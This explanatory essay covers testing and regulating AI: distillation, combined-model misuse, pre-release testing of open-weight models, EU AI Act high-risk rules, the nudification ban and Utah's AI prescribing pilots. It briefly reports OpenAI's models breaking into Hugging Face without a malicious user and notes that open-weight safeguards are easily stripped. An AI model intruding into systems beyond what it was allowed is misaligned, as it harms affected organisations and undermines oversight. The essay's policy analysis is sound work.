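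A distilled model (the student) learns mostly what the answers of another model (the teacher) demonstrate. If the teacher refuses questions about weapons, its answers won't directly teach the student about them. But skill at coding or science can still carry over, and the student won't necessarily learn to refuse the same requests. Testers therefore can't assume that a distilled model is safe because its teacher had good safeguards.

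In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The White House suggested that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. AI companies generally call such distillation a breach of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement, partly because the law on copyright in models is unsettled.

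Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed a day late. The letter did not defend unauthorised distillation, so a company could consistently sign it and still object to others copying its models.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, questions whether distillation explains most of China's progress. It points to the practice tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new tasks, and the companies following them, often Chinese, buy the same tasks later at a steep discount.

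How much distillation contributed matters for trade policy, but less for testing. If the accusations are right, some Chinese models got part of their ability from compute that their own totals don't include. If Interconnects is right, those developers would keep catching up even if distillation stopped. Either way, a regulator needs to test what the model can do.

### Models that are safe alone

Models that testers have judged safe individually can still be misused together. For example, a general-purpose model and a biological tool can make up for each other's limits. This weakens any system that clears models one at a time, even if its tests are perfect.

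Testers cannot test every combination of models, since a group of 40 contains 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. They could start with the pairs that seem most dangerous. Five frontier models and the 13 red biological tools make 65 pairs, and a tester could give a frontier agent access to several of the tools in one evaluation. The strongest agents are probably the best at using tools, which is another reason to test frontier models with good ones.

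Providers can also look for suspicious use after release. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints findings from RAND, explains that an attacker's activity may look ambiguous to each company and form a worrying pattern only when combined with what other companies see. Detecting that pattern would require companies to share warning signs through a central body. Even then, nobody could monitor an open-weight model running on a private computer, so part of the pattern might stay hidden.

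### Frontier tests as early warning

Supporters of frontier testing can reasonably argue, in reply to the evidence about open-weight models, that frontier tests give early warning of what those models will soon do. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

Whether a few months is enough depends on the danger. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months, but RAND (2026) warns that some protections against AI-enabled biological attacks will take years to build. Software fixes also protect users only once they are installed. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

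Abilities can also become much cheaper to use as they spread. In AISI's simulated network attack, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Defenders who plan only for what the closed model could do at its original price may underestimate the later threat.

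Testing closed models at the start of internal use would give defenders more warning, provided that developers tell them what they find. If a model spends two months in internal use before release, a four-month warning becomes six.

Frontier tests give early warning of an ability only when it appears first in a frontier model that somebody has tested. A chatbot's biology score shows little about what a protein-design tool can do, and a smaller developer can train a model specifically for hacking. Frontier tests also give no useful warning about nudification apps, which make fake nude images of real people, because the harm comes from how people use the apps.

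### Testing before the weights come out

A warning isn't enough for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them. AISI notes that users can also remove a model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor its use. When AISI tested recent open-weight models for hacking, their safeguards were barely an obstacle. A useful test therefore has to happen before the weights are public and measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

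Results from testing frontier models can greatly reduce the work this test takes. Once testers know which tasks revealed a danger in a closed model, they can run the same tasks on any open-weight model approaching that model's level. They would need the full set of expert tests only if the open-weight model did well or had unusual training. A capability screen, rather than a compute threshold, should trigger this testing so that it covers models like Kimi K2.5.

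Some developers already leave time for outside testing before they publish a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service about two weeks before publishing the weights, and outsiders could have tested it during that time. @IT reports that the wait between announcement and publication has generally grown, though increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews.

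Support for testing before release is compatible with support for open weights. During OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, closed models refused to help the company's defenders, who used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't. Both arguments are plausible for hacking, where the same model can help either side. The case for publishing a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon is much weaker, because its developer could give defenders access without releasing it to everyone.

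Tests before release would still miss capabilities that other people add later, for example by training the model further on hacking or biology material. Testers could partly anticipate this by doing similar training in a secure setting before release. But they can't foresee every later change, and a developer in a country that doesn't require testing can decline to take part.

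## Tools whose risk comes from their use

Most AI tools are neither frontier models nor specialised scientific ones. Organisations use them to block spam, sort documents, rank job applicants or decide which patient a nurse should see first. None of these tasks requires a very capable model, so a capability threshold would miss all of these tools.

A tool is low-risk if its mistakes do little damage and people can easily notice and correct them. A frontier model that drafts emails is usually low-risk because the sender reads each draft before sending it. A program that ranks job applicants is usually riskier, even if it is much simpler, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and the employer never finds out how well they would have done the job.

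Suppose a ranking tool passes 20% of men to the interview stage but only 16% of equally qualified women. If employers use it on 100,000 applications from each group, 4,000 fewer women get interviews than would at the men's rate. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily fix this, since it could learn the same bias from past hiring decisions.

### Whether danger belongs to the model

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most safety questions make sense only for a particular use. Their main example is phishing. An email asking someone to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary text, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer therefore couldn't reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

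They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, as email scanners are. In their view, any model can be misused, so red teams should give early warning of what attackers can do with AI. They accept a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also think their argument is weaker for bias and accidents than for deliberate misuse.

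Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Later events support this for the most dangerous abilities, which a model brings to every product built on it. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. By 2026 AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without a malicious user.

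Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for everyday tools. Testing a language model alone can't show whether a hiring tool built on it is fair, because fairness also depends on the job, the applicants and how recruiters use the tool's rankings. The tool therefore needs its own tests, even if it runs on a systemic-risk model that experts have already tested for hacking and weapons risks.

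### High-risk uses in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product. Many medical devices fall into this group. The other covers specific uses that Annex III to the Act lists under eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
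- education and training
- employment
- essential services, such as public benefits and credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

A tool used by a school or an employer is high-risk only if its purpose matches one of the listed uses. Under Vanschoren's two-tier scheme, by contrast, any model meant for a high-risk field would get fuller testing.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define a tool's purpose as what its provider intends, judged from the instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company markets a general chatbot for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer who uses an ordinary tool for a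 high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

A provider can exempt a tool with a listed use if the tool does one of four things:

1. **It performs a narrow procedural task**, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
2. **It improves finished human work**, for example by flagging contradictions in a report.
3. **It looks for patterns in past decisions**, such as inconsistent marking by a teacher, without replacing those decisions.
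4. **It prepares for an assessment**, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

A tool can't be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work. Having a person approve each decision doesn't exempt a tool either. A provider also can't split a high-risk tool into several exempt parts, because the Commission assesses the parts' combined effect on the decision.

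Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the tool in an EU database. Authorities can overrule them and impose fines. But a provider that wrongly decides its tool isn't on the list sees no reason to register it, so authorities may never learn about it.

The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for adopting it, and even the final version won't be binding.

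The European Union's Digital Omnibus delayed providers' duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Mondaq reports that the AI Act will apply to systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly. A biased hiring tool launched before December 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the rules, while a competitor launched in 2028 would have to comply from the start.

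### Classifying three tools

| Question | Spam filter | CV ranker | Emergency triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Act ban it? | No | No | No |
| Is it a regulated product that needs an outside check? | No | No | Often, as a medical device |
| Is its use listed in Annex III? | No | Yes, under employment | Yes, under essential services |
| Does it profile people? | Makes no difference | Yes | Yes, if it evaluates their health |
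| Can the provider claim an exemption? | Doesn't need one | No | No |
| Result | Not high-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

A spam filter stays outside the high-risk class no matter how capable its model is. If an employer adapts it to discard weak job applications, it becomes high-risk because its purpose has changed.

The CV ranker is high-risk because the Act lists tools that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. In its draft guidelines, the Commission rejects the argument that ranking is only a procedural task, because a ranking is a judgement about the applicants. A program that only converts CVs into a common format could probably claim an exemption. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a tool can still be high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision, if its output heavily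 influences who advances.

The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and the triage assistant can also qualify as a high-risk product if it is a medical device that needs an outside check. The provider would then follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. A program that only forwards patients' messages to the right clinic, without judging urgency, would be much easier to exempt.

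### What to test in each tool

The spam filter's provider could run a few thousand recent emails through the filter and count missed spam and blocked legitimate messages separately. The provider should check whether the filter blocks more legitimate mail in some languages than in others, and whether users can recover blocked messages. This might take a few days.

The CV ranker needs much more testing. Its provider should check whether high-ranked applicants do better in the job, and compare selection rates between groups. It could also submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of the applicant's background. The provider should watch recruiters use the tool too, because a warning to treat the ranking as advice does little if they only open the top ten applications.

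US federal agencies set a simple public standard for selection rates, the four-fifths rule, in their 1978 guidelines on hiring. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The invented ranker passes because 16% is exactly four-fifths of 20%, even though 4,000 women lose an interview because of it. The rule is therefore useful as a warning sign, but passing it doesn't show that a tool is fair. Small samples can also miss a gap of that size. A tester would need about 1,450 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

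Bias tests also require information about applicants that employers may not normally be allowed to use. The Digital Omnibus lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias if other data won't work, but they must delete it afterwards. The Act doesn't require an outside assessor for hiring tools, so providers check their own compliance. This is a weakness because applicants bear most of the harm and have no say in which tool is used.

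For the triage assistant, the most important figure is the share of emergencies that it wrongly treats as minor. Overall accuracy can be high even when this share is large. If one patient in 50 has an emergency, a tool that sends everyone to the waiting room misses every emergency but is still 98% accurate. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, testers would need about 300 emergency cases without a miss, which at that rate means records from about 15,000 patients. The hospital could then run the assistant alongside its nurses, without showing them the results, before letting it influence care.

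### The ban on nudification systems

Some tools are harmful enough that regulators don't need to grade them. Nudification apps need only modest image-editing ability and would pass any safety test for hacking or weapons capabilities, but the fake nude images they make can seriously harm the people shown.

The EU's Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Mondaq reports that providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

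The ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make such material, regardless of test results. It also applies if the system has another purpose but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without major technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Companies may not use a system to make such material either.

The second situation still calls for testing. The provider of a general image generator needs to know whether users can get past its safeguards, and it must correct reported misuse. Testing safeguards is as necessary for a small image model as for a large one.

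Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves. A model can't determine whether the person in a photograph has consented, so preventing these images within the model requires it to refuse all intimate images. They consider that trade-off worthwhile, but not the trade-off of refusing to write any emails. They had also found that open models add substantially to this risk. The ban can't remove copies of these models that people have already downloaded. Because the Act doesn't cover purely personal use, national criminal law has to deal with individuals who make such images at home.

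### Utah's prescribing pilot

Banning a tool makes sense when it has almost no legitimate use. If a tool is useful but makes consequential decisions, a regulator can instead supervise it closely at first and relax the supervision as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from the start-up Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Patients scan their faces and give their medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses a treatment. It can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

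| Stage | Prescriptions | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients | Approval before each prescription goes out |
| 2 | Next 400 patients | Weekly review after the prescriptions go out |
| 3 | After that | Monthly check of at least 10% |

The last check is monthly, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though some early reports described it as weekly. The office also requires two doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the software must not only reach a patient count. Its decisions must also match the doctors' at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. A severe adverse event sends the pilot back to full review.

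Nolla's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tried the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. Live use adds evidence that stored cases can't provide, such as whether patients take usable photographs and answer the questions honestly.

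Agreement is an imperfect measure, though, because doctors disagree with one another. In an earlier Utah pilot, software from Doctronic recommended renewing existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first doctor agreed with 91% of its recommendations, but in 97% of cases at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. Whether software meets a 95% requirement therefore depends partly on who reviews its recommendations.

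The later stages are also unlikely to reveal rare errors quickly. Even 500 prescriptions without a serious error would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 0.6%. If the software then issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious error in each 1,000, a 10% sample would include such an error about once every ten months. That delay is tolerable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, especially as patients can reach a doctor at any time, but it would be far too long for emergency triage.

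Utah requires more evidence where mistakes could do more harm. For a pilot in which an AI chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions, doctors must review 250 requests in advance, with 98% agreement, and another 1,000 afterwards, with 99% agreement, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). A good record with one group of medicines is weak evidence about another, and the state also changed Doctronic's conditions so that each group needs its own 250 prescriptions before supervision loosens.

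Critics doubt that AI should prescribe alone. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said such systems should meet the same high standards as people, and he didn't think they could. The pilot can test part of that claim, but only for mild to moderate acne in adults, because the software must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a doctor.

### Light testing and when to do more

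EU law doesn't require providers to put a tool like the spam filter through the high-risk tests. Some testing is still worthwhile, because a provider can't be sure that a tool is low-risk without checking how it fails. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard that NIST published in 2023, recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly while they are in use. For a low-risk tool, a reasonable minimum would be:

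- a short statement of what the tool is for, who will use it and what they shouldn't use it for
- a test on realistic examples, with each type of error counted separately and results compared across the main groups of users
- a brief attempt to misuse the tool or make it reveal private data
- a check that users can spot a mistake and get a person to correct it
- a record of complaints and failures, which somebody reviews regularly

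A company that builds on another developer's model should also read that model's test results and repeat its own short test whenever the developer updates the model. For a spam filter, all of this could fit on two or three pages.

A change in use is the clearest reason to move a tool to a higher tier. A program that summarises CVs needs fuller testing once it starts to recommend candidates, even if its model stays the same. A customer-service assistant also needs fuller testing once it can refuse refunds or close accounts, because its mistakes then take effect before anyone reviews them. Providers should also reassess a tool when it reaches many more people, when children or patients begin to rely on it, or when another system starts acting on its output.

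A serious failure should trigger fuller testing immediately, as it does in Utah. Complaints are a less reliable trigger, because people harmed by a tool may not know that it made the decision. An organisation that uses AI to rank or refuse people should therefore check a random sample of those decisions even if nobody has complained.
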